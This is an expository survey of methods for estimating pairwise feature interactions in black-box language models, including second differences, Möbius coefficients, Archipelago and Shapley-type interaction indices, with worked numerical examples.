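# Estimating pairwise feature interactions in black-box language models

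## Masked inputs and the definition of a pairwise interaction

A feature interaction is a joint effect of two or more parts of an input on a model's output, beyond what their separate effects explain. The idea comes from statistics and applies to any predictive model. In a language model, the parts are pieces of text. The usual example is "not bad", which is mild praise even though either word alone lowers a sentiment rating. A pairwise interaction is one between exactly two pieces of text. Researchers estimate these interactions to explain single outputs. For example, they may want to know why a classifier rated a review as positive, or which two documents in a long prompt jointly affected a chatbot's answer.

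The better-known explanation methods, such as SHAP and LIME, score each piece of text separately. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the limitation with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-feature methods mark "never" and "fails" as positive, although both words are usually negative. In one sense the scores are correct, since removing "never" makes the sentence negative, but they don't show that the words are positive here because together they form a double negative.

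### Features, kept sets and queries

A feature is any unit of text that the analyst chooses to mask, such as a token (a word or word fragment that a language model processes as one unit), a word, a sentence or a whole document. Kang and colleagues used words for film reviews and sentences for questions about Wikipedia articles. The choice determines which interactions can be measured, because a method that masks whole sentences cannot separate the effects of two words in the same sentence.

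To mask a feature is to delete it or put a neutral placeholder where it stood. The features left in place form the kept set, S. "Her acting never fails to impress" has six words, so masking the third gives "Her acting ___ fails to impress", with a kept set of five. Each word is either kept or masked, which makes 2⁶ = 64 possible kept sets for this sentence and 2ⁿ for an input with n features. One call to the model on one masked version is a query. (Readers who turn to *SPEX* should know that Kang and colleagues introduce S as the set of masked words, the reverse of the convention below.)

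Each query must produce a single number, the output score f(S). For a sentiment classifier, this can be the logit of the positive class, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Generated text needs a further rule to produce a score, which is most often the probability that the model assigns to its original answer when parts of the prompt are missing. Much of the literature calls f the value function, a term from cooperative game theory, where S is a coalition of players and f(S) is what the coalition earns. The score is specific to one input, so an interaction found in one review describes the model's behaviour on that review and may be absent in the next.

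A black box is a model that one can query but whose weights, gradients and activations are hidden. *The Weighted Möbius Score* (Jiang, 2023) calls a method "model-agnostic" if it assumes nothing about a model's architecture, training or mathematical properties. Such a method will run on a black box if it needs only outputs. Methods that use gradients or Hessians (matrices of second derivatives), such as the one in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), need access that a black box does not provide.

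Black-box models differ in what they return. Kang and colleagues studied OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o mini with a score based on the logit of one answer word, "true". Jiang had only the text of ChatGPT's replies, and scored a reply 1 if it contained the correct answer and 0 if not. Both are valid output scores, but the yes-or-no score misses any change that doesn't switch the answer between right and wrong. Because the procedure needs only a model's outputs, it can be reused on other models. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) calls SPEX highly transferable for this reason, but notes that its tests cover only a handful of datasets.

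### The second difference

Take two features, i and j, and let T be the set of other features that stay in place while one tests the pair. T is the context. Four queries settle how the pair behaves in it: one with both features, one with each alone, one with neither. The pairwise interaction is

Δᵢⱼ f(T) = f(T with i and j) − f(T with i) − f(T with j) + f(T)

The last term, f(T), appears because each effect is measured relative to f(T). The effect of i alone is f(T with i) − f(T), the effect of j alone is f(T with j) − f(T), and the effect of both is f(T with i and j) − f(T). Subtracting the two separate effects from the joint one subtracts f(T) once and adds it twice, which gives the formula above, called a second difference or discrete derivative. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, point out that this is also the effect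 of i when j is present minus the effect of i when j is absent, which is often easier to use. Swapping i and j doesn't change the result.

The second difference also has a geometric interpretation, given in *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020). The four scores are treated as heights above the corners of a rectangle. If one plane passes through all four points, the second difference is zero and the features' effects add. Otherwise, the size of the second difference measures how far the points are from lying on a plane.

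A positive value indicates synergy, meaning that the pair contributes more than the sum of its parts. Suppose a question needs two documents, each with half of the answer. If either one alone leaves the score at 0 and both together raise it to 1, the interaction is +1. A negative value means that the pair contributes less than the sum, usually because the two parts are redundant. If two documents state the same fact and either is enough, the score is 0 with neither document and 1 with one or both, so the interaction is −1. A negative value can also appear when one word cancels another, as "hardly" does to "impressive", so one has to check the four scores to distinguish cancellation from redundancy.

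The labels "synergy" and "redundancy" fit only when the features push the score upward. Tsang and colleagues discuss "bad" and "awful" in one review. Both words lower the sentiment score, but because they largely repeat each other, together they lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects. The second difference is therefore positive, which would normally indicate synergy, even though the words are redundant. If the score measured negative sentiment instead, the second difference would be negative.

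Jiang reports both positive and negative interactions in real sentences. In "This movie was not bad", the pair "not" and "bad" has a positive interaction, while each word alone has a negative effect. In a review that calls a film "a jolly surprise", "jolly" and "surprise" each have a positive effect alone, but their interaction is negative. This second pattern is called saturation. Jiang obtained these values by intervening on the hidden representations of BERT-large, an open model, so they are not black-box measurements, but the interaction is calculated the same way.

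### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The features are three words from the film review, "never", "fails" and "impress", and f is a sentiment score in which positive means favourable. Three features give eight kept sets.

| Kept set | Output score f(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| never | −1 |
| fails | −1 |
| impress | +1 |
| never, fails | 0 |
| never, impress | −1 |
| fails, impress | −1 |
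| never, fails, impress | +2 |

A single-feature score depends on which other features are present. Masking "never" in the full phrase lowers the score from +2 to −1, so the word seems to contribute +3. When "never" is the only word left unmasked, it contributes −1.

Now the pair "never" and "fails". With "impress" masked, the context is empty and the interaction is

f(never, fails) − f(never) − f(fails) + f(none) = 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2

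With "impress" kept, it is

f(all three) − f(never, impress) − f(fails, impress) + f(impress) = 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5

In the second result, "impress" alone scores +1, and adding either negative word lowers the score by 2. If the effects were purely additive, adding both would lower it by 4. Adding both instead raises it by 1, so the interaction is +5. Repetition of the kind seen with "bad" and "awful" can't produce a value this large. If the second negative word added nothing to the first, the score would stay at −1 and the interaction would be +2. The remaining 3 comes from the second negative word reversing the effect of the first, which raises the score from −1 to +2.

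So the same two words, in the same review, have an interaction of 2 or of 5. Both values are correct because the second difference depends on the context. A description of the interaction between "never" and "fails" is therefore incomplete unless it states which other words were present. Tsang and colleagues similarly observe that in "not very bad", "not" interacts with the pair "very" and "bad", so the pair has a different effect in isolation than in the phrase.

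### Möbius coefficients

To see where the extra 3 comes from, one can split the output score into pieces, one for each set of features, so that every piece holds only what the smaller sets leave unexplained. These pieces are the Möbius coefficients. For a set S the coefficient is

a(S) = sum over all subsets R of S of (−1)^(|S| − |R|) × f(R)

where |S| is the number of features in S. In words: take the score of the full set, subtract the scores of the subsets with one feature fewer, add those with two fewer, and carry on with alternating signs down to the empty set. Game theorists know the same quantity as the Harsanyi dividend, the surplus that a coalition earns beyond what its smaller coalitions already account for. Applied to the table, the rule gives:

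| Set | Calculation | Möbius coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| never | −1 − 0 | −1 |
| fails | −1 − 0 | −1 |
| impress | 1 − 0 | +1 |
| never, fails | 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 | +2 |
| never, impress | −1 + 1 − 1 + 0 | −1 |
| fails, impress | −1 + 1 − 1 + 0 | −1 |
| never, fails, impress | 2 − 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 | +3 |

The eight coefficients hold the same information as the eight scores, because the score of any kept set is the sum of the coefficients of all its subsets. For the full phrase, that sum is −1 − 1 + 1 + 2 − 1 − 1 + 3 = 2, which matches its score.

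For a pair, the Möbius coefficient equals the second difference in the empty context, here +2. In any other context, the interaction is the sum of the coefficients of every set made of the pair plus some, all or none of the features in T:

Δᵢⱼ f(T) = sum over all subsets L of T of a({i, j} with L)

To prove this, we write each of the four scores in the second difference as a sum of coefficients. The coefficient of a set with neither i nor j appears in all four sums, twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, so it cancels. The coefficient of a set with i but not j appears in f(T with i and j) and f(T with i) with opposite signs, so it also cancels, and the same holds for sets with j but not i. Only the coefficients of sets with both features remain, and each appears once. *GRALIS* (2026) gives this identity explicitly for pairs, and Gevaert and Saeys give it for interactions of any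 order (the number of features in the set).

With "impress" in the context, the interaction of "never" and "fails" is the pair's own coefficient plus the triple's, 2 + 3 = 5. The triple's coefficient can also change the sign of a pair's interaction. "Never" and "impress" have a coefficient of −1, because "never" negates the praise, but when "fails" is present their interaction is −1 + 3 = +2. In general, a pair's interaction is the same in every context only if the coefficients of all larger sets that contain the pair are zero. Otherwise, an analyst who wants one number per pair has to choose a context or a way to combine contexts, and different choices give different numbers from the same data.

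Jiang's measurements on ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo, queried through OpenAI's API) show the effect in a real model. The task was to join the last letters of the two words in a name. The prompt contained a solved example, "Bill Gates", with three sentences of working that served as the features: the first gave the last letter of "Bill", the second gave the last letter of "Gates", and the third joined them. Jiang averaged the scores over the 77 names, out of 100, on which the model failed with all three sentences removed, so the score of the empty set is 0 by construction. The share of correct answers was 1.000 with the first sentence alone, 0.987 with the second alone, and 1.000 with both. The Möbius coefficient of this pair is −0.987, which indicates almost complete redundancy. The coefficient of the triple is +0.558, so keeping the third sentence weakens the interaction between the first two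 to −0.429.

A positive third-order coefficient can come from pure redundancy, so that +0.558 is not evidence that the three sentences work together. When any one of three features is enough for a score of 1, and the score cannot go higher, the formula gives +1 for each feature, −1 for each pair and +1 for the triple. The triple's +1 restores the overlap that the pairs have subtracted too many times. Jiang's numbers follow this pattern closely. The everyday words for the sign of a pair therefore do not carry over to larger sets.

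### What an estimate has to assume

The definitions above are exact, but estimating these quantities from a real language model requires several assumptions. Most disputes in the field are about one of them.

Masking must approximate the absence of a feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, phrase the choice behind every value function as "What does feature absence mean?" and hold that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. If a placeholder changes the output, every f(S) contains that change. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) notes that every way of masking has a weakness and uses a mask token inserted at the level of embeddings, the numerical vectors that represent words inside the model. Users who can send only text cannot insert a token at that level.

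The model's output must also be reduced to a number on a sensible scale, because features whose effects add in log-odds can interact in probabilities.

The formulas treat f(S) as one fixed value, but a language model that samples its words can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) therefore argues for comparing distributions of answers. Setting the sampling temperature to 0, so that the model picks the most likely word at each step, reduces this variation but does not eliminate it. Jiang used this setting, and the number of names on which ChatGPT failed without the demonstration still changed from 77 to 76 between two experiments. Taking differences between scores magnifies the noise. If each score has an independent random error of the same typical size, a second difference has twice that error, and a Möbius coefficient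 of order three has about 2.8 times that error. Averaging repeated queries reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as many queries.

The last assumption is that the available queries are enough. Twenty features have 1,048,576 possible kept sets. A document of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs, and testing each pair once, with everything else masked, takes 500,501 queries. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that each masked version requires a call to the model, while the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of features. Nobody measures them all on a long text. Every practical method instead assumes that some contexts matter more than others, or that most interactions are close to zero.

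These constraints have led to four views of what to estimate. Tsang and colleagues test each pair in only two contexts, one with all other features kept and one with all of them masked, and assume that the mixed contexts matter little. An older approach from game theory combines all contexts into one weighted average per pair. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices do this, and both give 3.5 for "never" and "fails". Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) review and extend this approach in *Faith-Shap*. Kang and colleagues assume sparsity, meaning that few of the possible interactions are large. They fit a surrogate, a simple function that predicts f(S) from the kept set, and read the interactions off it. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) keeps the Möbius coefficients themselves, 2 for the pair and 3 for the triple, and treats the few large ones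 as concepts that the network has encoded, which is a claim about the model and not only about its outputs.

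## Testing each pair within the sentence

The most direct way to estimate an interaction is to choose one context, usually the full text, and measure the second difference there. Each estimate comes from four output scores, and anyone can check it by reading the four texts that produced them. If the context is the full text, those four texts lack at most two features, so the model receives something close to what a person might have written.

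### Leave-two-out testing

The method extends leave-one-out testing, which removes one feature at a time and records the change in the output score. For prompts with several sources, *AttriBoT* (2024) defines leave-one-out as the drop in the log-probability of the model's response when one source is removed. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) applies it to single prompt words and records the size of the change but not its sign. The size is enough to rank words, but testing pairs also requires the sign, because the test subtracts one effect from another.

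Redundancy is the main reason to go beyond removing one word at a time. *Double Trouble* (2021) shows a sentence that a classifier labels positive with a confidence of 1.0 whichever single word is removed. Every word therefore has a leave-one-out score of about zero, although the words must be jointly responsible for the label. *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026), which covers legal texts, likewise points out that removing words one at a time cannot find a gain that appears only when several are removed together.

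Leave-two-out testing therefore also removes every pair. If N is the full set of features, the interaction is

Iᵢⱼ = f(N) − f(N without i) − f(N without j) + f(N without i and j)

Testing a pair within the sentence means taking the second difference with all other features kept. In the worked example, this was 5 for "never" and "fails". Two documents that state the same fact get −1, as before, whereas leave-one-out would have given each of them a score of zero.

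Pairs share most of their scores. The full text serves every pair, and the text without "never" serves every pair that contains "never". The total is one query for the full text, n for the single removals and one for each pair:

1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

With 100 features, leave-two-out takes 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 queries, compared with 19,800 if each pair used four queries of its own. With 200 features it takes 20,101, so doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the number of queries. Leave-one-out can be approximated with fewer queries. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta et al., 2026) estimates all n single-feature effects with a number of model calls that depends on the permitted error and not on n, provided that the model satisfies a stability condition. The theorem concerns single features, but nearly all of the queries in leave-two-out are for removing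 pairs.

### Archipelago

Archipelago is the two-context method of Tsang and colleagues. It needs only queries, and after testing the pairs it combines them into larger groups.

The method begins by computing each pair's second difference in the full context and in the fully masked one. The full context reveals interactions that need many other features. In a cat photograph, for example, the ear and the nose may affect the label only if the fur is visible. The masked context gives every pair the same neutral background, which the method uses again when it attributes effects to groups.

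The two results are then squared and averaged to give the strength of the pair:

strength(i, j) = ½ × [(Δᵢⱼ with all others kept)² + (Δᵢⱼ with all others masked)²]

In the worked example, "never" and "fails" have interactions of 5 and 2 in the two contexts, so their strength is (25 + 4)/2 = 14.5. "Never" and "impress" have interactions of +2 and −1, which gives 2.5, and "fails" and "impress" also get 2.5. Squaring prevents +2 and −1 from partly canceling. However, the strength no longer distinguishes synergy from redundancy, and the context with the larger effect dominates it. Using two contexts also doubles the number of queries, to 10,102 for 100 features.

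Next, the analyst keeps the strongest few pairs and merges any that overlap. If "a" pairs with "b" and "b" pairs with "c", they form one group of three. Tsang and colleagues justify this by noting that whenever a larger set of features interacts, all the pairs inside it interact too, so merging cannot split a true group. However, merging can create a false group if "b" interacts separately with "a" and with "c" but the three have no joint effect beyond those two pairs. The analyst also chooses how many pairs to keep. Tsang and colleagues used three for sentences and five for images, and offered a slider to change the number.

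The last step gives each group I an attribution:

φ(I) = f(only I kept) − f(everything masked)

The strength determines which words belong together, while φ measures how far the group moves the output and in which direction. "Bad" and "awful" have a positive interaction because they overlap, but their attribution is negative. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) contrasts φ with group ablation, which removes the group from the full text and measures the loss.

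If the groups do not interact with one another, their attributions add up to the difference in output score between the full text and the fully masked text. Tsang and colleagues call this completeness. It holds because the score is then a constant plus one term per group, so subtracting the fully masked score from the score with only one group unmasked cancels the constant and every other group's term.

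Keeping only the strongest pairs can break this condition. If the analyst keeps one pair in the worked example, the groups are "never fails", with an attribution of 0, and "impress", with +1. These attributions add up to 1, but the full phrase scores 2. The missing 1 comes from interactions between "impress" and the other two words. Keeping a second pair merges all three words into one group with an attribution of 2, which is complete but shows only that the phrase as a whole is favourable.

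The removal version gives a useful check. Tsang and colleagues prove that it is also complete, and the two versions agree when the groups are separate. For "never fails", removal gives 2 − 1 = 1 and isolation gives 0. This difference shows that the group's effect still depends on a word outside it.

### The sentiment experiments

Tsang and colleagues evaluated the attributions on a BERT model fine-tuned to classify sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews in which people rated both phrases and whole sentences. They masked each token with an underscore. For each method, they computed the correlation between the top and bottom 10% of its attributions and the human ratings.

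| Method | Correlation for single words | Correlation for phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Archipelago, group kept alone | 0.745 | 0.836 |
| Sampling Occlusion, a method for adjacent words | 0.670 | 0.794 |
| Shapley Taylor index | 0.657 | 0.286 |
| Group removed from the full text | 0.333 | 0.639 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.160 | −0.018 |

Archipelago did best on both measures, but the comparison favours it. Blanking out everything except a phrase gives something close to the classifier's sentiment score for that phrase, and phrase sentiment is what the human raters supplied. The two Shapley indices measure departure from additivity, and for "bad" and "awful" this departure has the opposite sign to the sentiment. The correlations are good evidence that people will find the attributions sensible, but much weaker evidence that the method has found the pairs on which BERT relies, since a model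 can base its label on features that no human rater would use.

These 2020 results are from a small classifier with a fixed set of labels, and they do not establish how well the method works on generated text. Archipelago is still a standard comparison method. *H-Sets* (2026) uses it on image classifiers, with the number of groups fixed at five.

### When the interacting words are far apart

For a text of 100 words, testing only the 99 adjacent pairs would reduce the number of leave-two-out queries from 5,051 to 200. Several text methods have used some form of this shortcut.

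*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) proposes HEDGE, a method that divides a text step by step. Starting with the whole text, HEDGE considers every possible cut and makes the one where the interaction between the two sides is weakest. It then repeats the search over all the pieces until only single words remain, so strongly interacting neighbours stay together longest. To limit computation, HEDGE considers only two neighbouring spans as context and masks everything further away. Each of these spans can be present or absent, which gives four second differences. HEDGE averages them with weights of 1/3 when both spans are present, 1/3 when neither is, and 1/6 for each mixed case.

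The hierarchy can expose errors in a classifier. On one positive review, HEDGE showed that BERT combined "never" and "fails" and predicted the correct label, while an LSTM, an older type of neural network, missed the combination and predicted the wrong one. Chen and colleagues also asked nine people to guess the LSTM's predictions on 100 film reviews, showing them only the top-scoring phrase from each explanation. The guesses matched the model's predictions 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME and 82% with leave-one-out. This is a modest gain over single-word methods, and because participants saw only one phrase, the experiment tested the choice of phrase more than the interactions behind it.

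A method that cuts text into continuous spans cannot group two distant words without including everything between them. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) includes a prompt with a question about whether a recipe suits a vegan guest, followed by a sentence that lists honey butter among the ingredients. The answer depends on "vegan" and "honey butter" together, but a test of adjacent words would only examine pairs like "vegan guest" and would miss this one. Interacting words can also be far apart within a single sentence. In a review that calls a film "lousy" and later "unwatchable", Archipelago linked a piece of "lousy" to the "un" in "unwatchable".

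In tasks that compare two sentences, the prediction depends on interactions between words in one sentence and words in the other. *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sentence about a man playing an electric guitar on stage and another about a man playing a banjo on the floor. A classifier correctly labels them as contradictory, and the relevant words are "guitar" and "banjo". The paper's method, GMASK, assigns each word a probability of belonging to each of several groups. It then keeps one group at a time and adjusts the probabilities so that the important groups reproduce the original prediction. Another term in the objective spreads each sentence's words across the groups, so that a group can contain words from both sentences.

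GMASK does not test every pair, so its computation grows with the number of words times the number of groups, rather than with the square of the number of words. Its developers evaluated it by removing up to ten of the top-ranked words and averaging the fall in the model's confidence. With BERT on a set of paired Quora questions, the average fall was 0.309, against 0.232 for the best method that learned a separate mask for each word. On a dataset of sentence pairs labelled for entailment and contradiction, GMASK's lead over the best competitor was smaller, at 0.319 to 0.310.

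GMASK learns its masks by gradient descent through the word embeddings, so it can't be used on a black-box model, although its developers call it model-agnostic. It also returns groups and word scores but no second difference, and two words can share a group because both are important, even if they don't interact. For a black-box model, the only safe way to find distant interacting pairs by direct testing is to test every distant pair.

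### Pairs that depend on other words

The main objection to this approach is that one or two contexts may not represent the rest. Suppose a prompt contains four documents. Documents A, B and C each supply one step of an argument, and D states the answer. The score is 1 if D is present or if A, B and C are all present, and 0 otherwise. With C present and D masked, A and B have an interaction of +1, because the argument needs both. Their interaction is 0 in the full prompt, since D supplies the answer, and also 0 when C and D are both masked, since the argument is missing a step. Leave-two-out and Archipelago therefore both give the pair a value of 0.

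Merging pairs recovers part of what the pair test loses. D is redundant with each of the other three documents in the full prompt, so Archipelago gives the pairs A–D, B–D and C–D a strength of 0.5 each. If the analyst keeps these pairs, they merge into one group of all four documents. That group is correct, but it doesn't show that the model can answer from either A, B and C together or D alone.

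The choice of contexts can also exaggerate a pair's interaction. Tsang and colleagues tested detection on artificial functions, one of which has 40 features and includes a rule that applies only when 20 particular features are all present. Two features that belong only to this rule interact when the other 18 are kept, which is true in one of every 262,144 possible contexts. Archipelago gives that case half of the total weight. It ranked the interacting pairs perfectly on this function, while the Shapley interaction index did no better than chance. This is a success if the question is how much the pair matters to the text as written, but the pair hardly matters to most masked versions of the text. Tsang and colleagues built the function to contain the kind of interaction that their two contexts reveal, so the perfect score does not show how often real models behave this way.

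They answer the objection by explicitly assuming that kept and masked features do not combine to produce interactions among more than three features. They argue that an underscore has no meaning, so "bad", "terrible" and "horrible" should not form a special combination with an underscore in place of "awful". This is plausible for underscores, but it does not cover the four documents. Masking D matters there because it removes an alternative source of the answer, which any placeholder would do, however meaningless.

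Even the claim about placeholders needs checking for each model. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports a test on an artificial language whose only rule is that the first two symbols must match. A method scored 1 if it always ranked those two symbols as the strongest pair. Archipelago scored 0.30, 0.24 or 1.00, depending on what replaced the masked symbols.

Tsang and colleagues also offer an experiment to support stopping at two contexts. They started with the full sentence, added the fully masked context, then added random contexts one at a time, and checked how much the list of the strongest five or ten pairs changed. On BERT, the list changed a great deal with the second context and soon stabilized from the third onward. Some of that stability comes from averaging, because a third context has only a third of the weight and a tenth context only a tenth. The large change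 at the second step is harder to explain this way, and it counts against using leave-two-out in the full text alone, because many of the strongest pairs in the full sentence dropped off the list once the fully masked context was included.

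## Averaging each pair over all contexts

Archipelago missed the interaction between documents A and B in the four-document prompt because it skips mixed contexts. The interaction is +1 in one of the pair's four contexts and 0 in the other three, so its equally weighted average is 0.25.

Contexts need not be weighted equally, and the choice of weights matters more as the text gets longer. Game theorists first state the conditions that any acceptable rule must meet, called axioms, and then work out which weights satisfy them. They began with single players. The Shapley value adds players to a coalition one at a time in random order and credits each with the average change in earnings when that player joins. SHAP applies the same rule to features. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) traces the version for pairs to Guillermo Owen in 1972 and the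 extension to larger sets to Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens in 1999.

### Four ways to weight the contexts

One random procedure describes all four indices that dominate the literature on pairs. Each repetition draws a keep rate x between 0 and 1, keeps each of the other n − 2 features independently with probability x, and takes the second difference of the pair in the resulting context. The index is the average of these second differences over many repetitions. The four indices differ only in the distribution of x, as shown by the integrals that Tsai and colleagues collect.

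The Shapley interaction index makes every keep rate equally likely. As a result, each context size has the same total weight, and a single context with k features has the weight

k! (n − k − 2)! / (n − 1)!

The Banzhaf interaction index fixes the keep rate at one half, so every context has weight 1/2ⁿ⁻². In a long text, nearly all contexts contain about half the words.

The Shapley–Taylor index favours low keep rates, with a density of 2(1 − x). Dhamdhere and colleagues define it through random orderings: shuffle the features and use those that come before both members of the pair as the context. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, a context with k features has the weight

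2 / (n × C(n − 1, k))

Faith-Shap favours middle keep rates, with a density of 6x(1 − x). The weight of a context with k features is

6 (k + 1)! (n − k − 1)! / (n + 1)!

The formulas for Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap apply to explanations that score only single features and pairs. If the analyst also scores triples, a pair's scores under these two indices change, but its Shapley and Banzhaf scores stay the same.

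| Index | Keep rate | "never" and "fails" | Documents A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | all equally likely | 3.5 | 0.167 |
| Banzhaf interaction | always one half | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley–Taylor | mostly low | 3 | 0.167 |
| Faith-Shap | mostly middling | 3.5 | 0.2 |

The pair "never" and "fails" has only two contexts, with second differences of 2 and 5. Three of the indices weight them equally, which gives an average of 3.5. Shapley–Taylor gives two thirds of the weight to the empty context, which lowers the average to 3.

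### Weights on the Möbius coefficients

The same averages can be written as sums of Möbius coefficients, which makes it easier to see how each index treats larger interactions. Take a set of t features that contains the pair. Its coefficient enters the pair's second difference only when the other t − 2 members are all present. At keep rate x, that happens with probability xᵗ⁻². Averaging this probability over the keep rates gives the weight of the coefficient:

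| Number of features in the set | Shapley 1/(t − 1) | Banzhaf 1/2ᵗ⁻² | Shapley–Taylor 2/(t(t − 1)) | Faith-Shap 6/(t(t + 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.0039 | 0.022 | 0.055 |

A pair's score is its own coefficient plus a fraction of the coefficient of every larger set that contains the pair. For "never" and "fails", the pair's coefficient is 2 and the triple's is 3. Shapley, Banzhaf and Faith-Shap give 2 + 3/2 = 3.5, and Shapley–Taylor gives 2 + 3/3 = 3.

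Shapley and Banzhaf scores agree whenever no interaction involves more than three features, but they can differ when four or more interact. Suppose a question needs four documents, each with one step of an argument, and the score is 1 only when all four are in the prompt. The only non-zero coefficient is the +1 for the full set. Any two of the documents interact only when the other two are present. Shapley gives that context a weight of 1/3 and Banzhaf gives it 1/4, so every pair scores 1/3 under Shapley and 1/4 under Banzhaf.

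Archipelago gives half of its weight to the context that reveals Tsang and colleagues' 20-feature rule. Shapley gives that context a weight of 1/19, Faith-Shap 1/70, Shapley–Taylor 1/190 and Banzhaf 1/262,144. If a conclusion depends on twenty pieces of evidence at once, an analyst will practically never see that dependence in Banzhaf scores.

Jiang explains two of these weights as ways of dividing a set's coefficient. The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as one player and divides the coefficient equally between that player and the remaining t − 2 members, so the pair gets one of t − 1 shares. Shapley–Taylor divides the coefficient equally among all t(t − 1)/2 pairs in the set. Only the Shapley–Taylor shares add up to the coefficient, because the Shapley interaction index repeats its division for every pair.

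### The axioms

All four indices satisfy three axioms. Linearity means that if the output score is a weighted sum of two scores, each pair's interaction is the same weighted sum of that pair's interactions in the two scores. Symmetry requires two features with identical effects in every context to have identical interactions with any third feature. The dummy axiom requires a feature that never changes the score to have no interactions.

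A fourth axiom, efficiency, requires the scores of all single features and pairs to add up to the difference between the model's output on the full text and its output on the fully masked text. Tsang and colleagues called this property completeness. The Shapley value is the only index for single features that satisfies all four axioms, but many indices for pairs satisfy them, so the inventors of each index added a condition or dropped one of the four.

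| Condition | Shapley | Banzhaf | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity, symmetry, dummy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Efficiency | no | no | yes | yes |
| Recursion | yes | yes | no | no |
| 2-efficiency | no | yes | no | no |
| Interaction distribution | no | no | yes | no |
| Best fit to the output scores | no | no | no | yes |

Recursion requires the Shapley interaction of "never" and "fails" to equal the Shapley value of "never" when "fails" is always present, minus its value when "fails" is always masked. In the worked example, these values are 2 and −1.5, so the interaction is 3.5. This gives the index a clear meaning but conflicts with efficiency. The ordinary Shapley values of the three words are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which already add up to the full difference of 2, so including the three pair scores makes the total too large by 4.5.

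The 2-efficiency axiom requires that if the analyst merges two features into one, the merged feature's interaction with a third equals the sum of the two original features' interactions with it. This is useful for text, where the division into features is often arbitrary. In the task that needs all four documents, each pair has a Banzhaf interaction of 1/4. Merging two documents leaves three features, and the merged document has an interaction of 1/2 with each of the others, which equals 1/4 + 1/4. The Shapley interaction is also 1/2 after the merger, but the two earlier values add up to 2/3, so the Shapley result depends on whether the analyst counts the two texts as one document or two.

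Shapley–Taylor is based on a condition called interaction distribution, which bars single features from receiving any part of a larger interaction. The score of a single word is its effect when every other word is masked, and the pairs receive everything that larger sets contribute.

Faith-Shap replaces such conditions with a regression. Tsai and colleagues look for the constant, single-feature scores and pair scores that best predict f(S), where the prediction for a kept set is the sum of the scores of all the features and pairs it contains. The regression minimises the squared error, and the error for a kept set of size s counts with the weight

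(n − 1) / (C(n, s) × s × (n − s))

The weight is infinite for the fully masked text and the full text, so the prediction must be exact for both, which guarantees efficiency. With single features only, the same regression gives ordinary Shapley values, which is why Tsai and colleagues regard Faith-Shap as the natural extension of Shapley values. They prove that Faith-Shap is the only index of this regression type that satisfies all four original axioms. If every kept set has the same weight instead, the regression gives an index they call Faith-Banzhaf, whose pair scores equal the Banzhaf interactions.

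Their general formula gives the score of a set S with s features when the largest sets in the explanation have ℓ features:

score(S) = a(S) + (−1)^(ℓ − s) × s/(ℓ + s) × C(ℓ, s) × sum over T of [C(t − 1, ℓ) / C(t + ℓ − 1, ℓ + s)] × a(T)

The sum runs over all sets T that contain S and have more than ℓ features, and t is the number of features in T. With ℓ = 2, the formula gives pairs the weight 6/(t(t + 1)) from the table above. For a single feature, the coefficient of each larger set T has the weight −2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)), whose minus sign matters in the dispute between the two efficient indices.

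### The dispute over additivity and larger interactions

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue against the Shapley interaction index using a function of three features. Each feature adds 1 to the score, and having all three present adds a further c. Shapley–Taylor gives 1 to each feature and c/3 to each pair, as most people would expect. The Shapley interaction index gives c/2 to each pair, for a total of 3c/2. Its pair scores for an interaction among t features sum to t/2 times the interaction's coefficient, so the excess depends on t.

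An analyst can restore the correct total by subtracting half of each pair's interaction from the Shapley value of each of its two features. Each feature in the example then has a score of 1 − c/6. (Dhamdhere and colleagues print 1 − c/3, but their definition gives 1 − c/6, the only value that makes the scores add up to the correct total.) With c = 12, every feature has a score of −1, even though adding it to any context raises the output by at least 1.

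The second case from Dhamdhere and colleagues is a majority vote among three features, where the score is 1 if at least two are present. The Shapley interaction of every pair is 0. Shapley–Taylor gives 1/3 to each pair and 0 to each single feature, which they find more sensible because no feature can produce a score of 1 alone. But 0 is a correct average of the pair's interactions in two contexts. When the third feature is masked, the score is 1 only if both of the others are present, so they interact at +1. When the third is present, either of the others is enough, so they interact at −1. Any index that returns one number per pair hides this reversal, and 1/3 describes it no better than 0 does.

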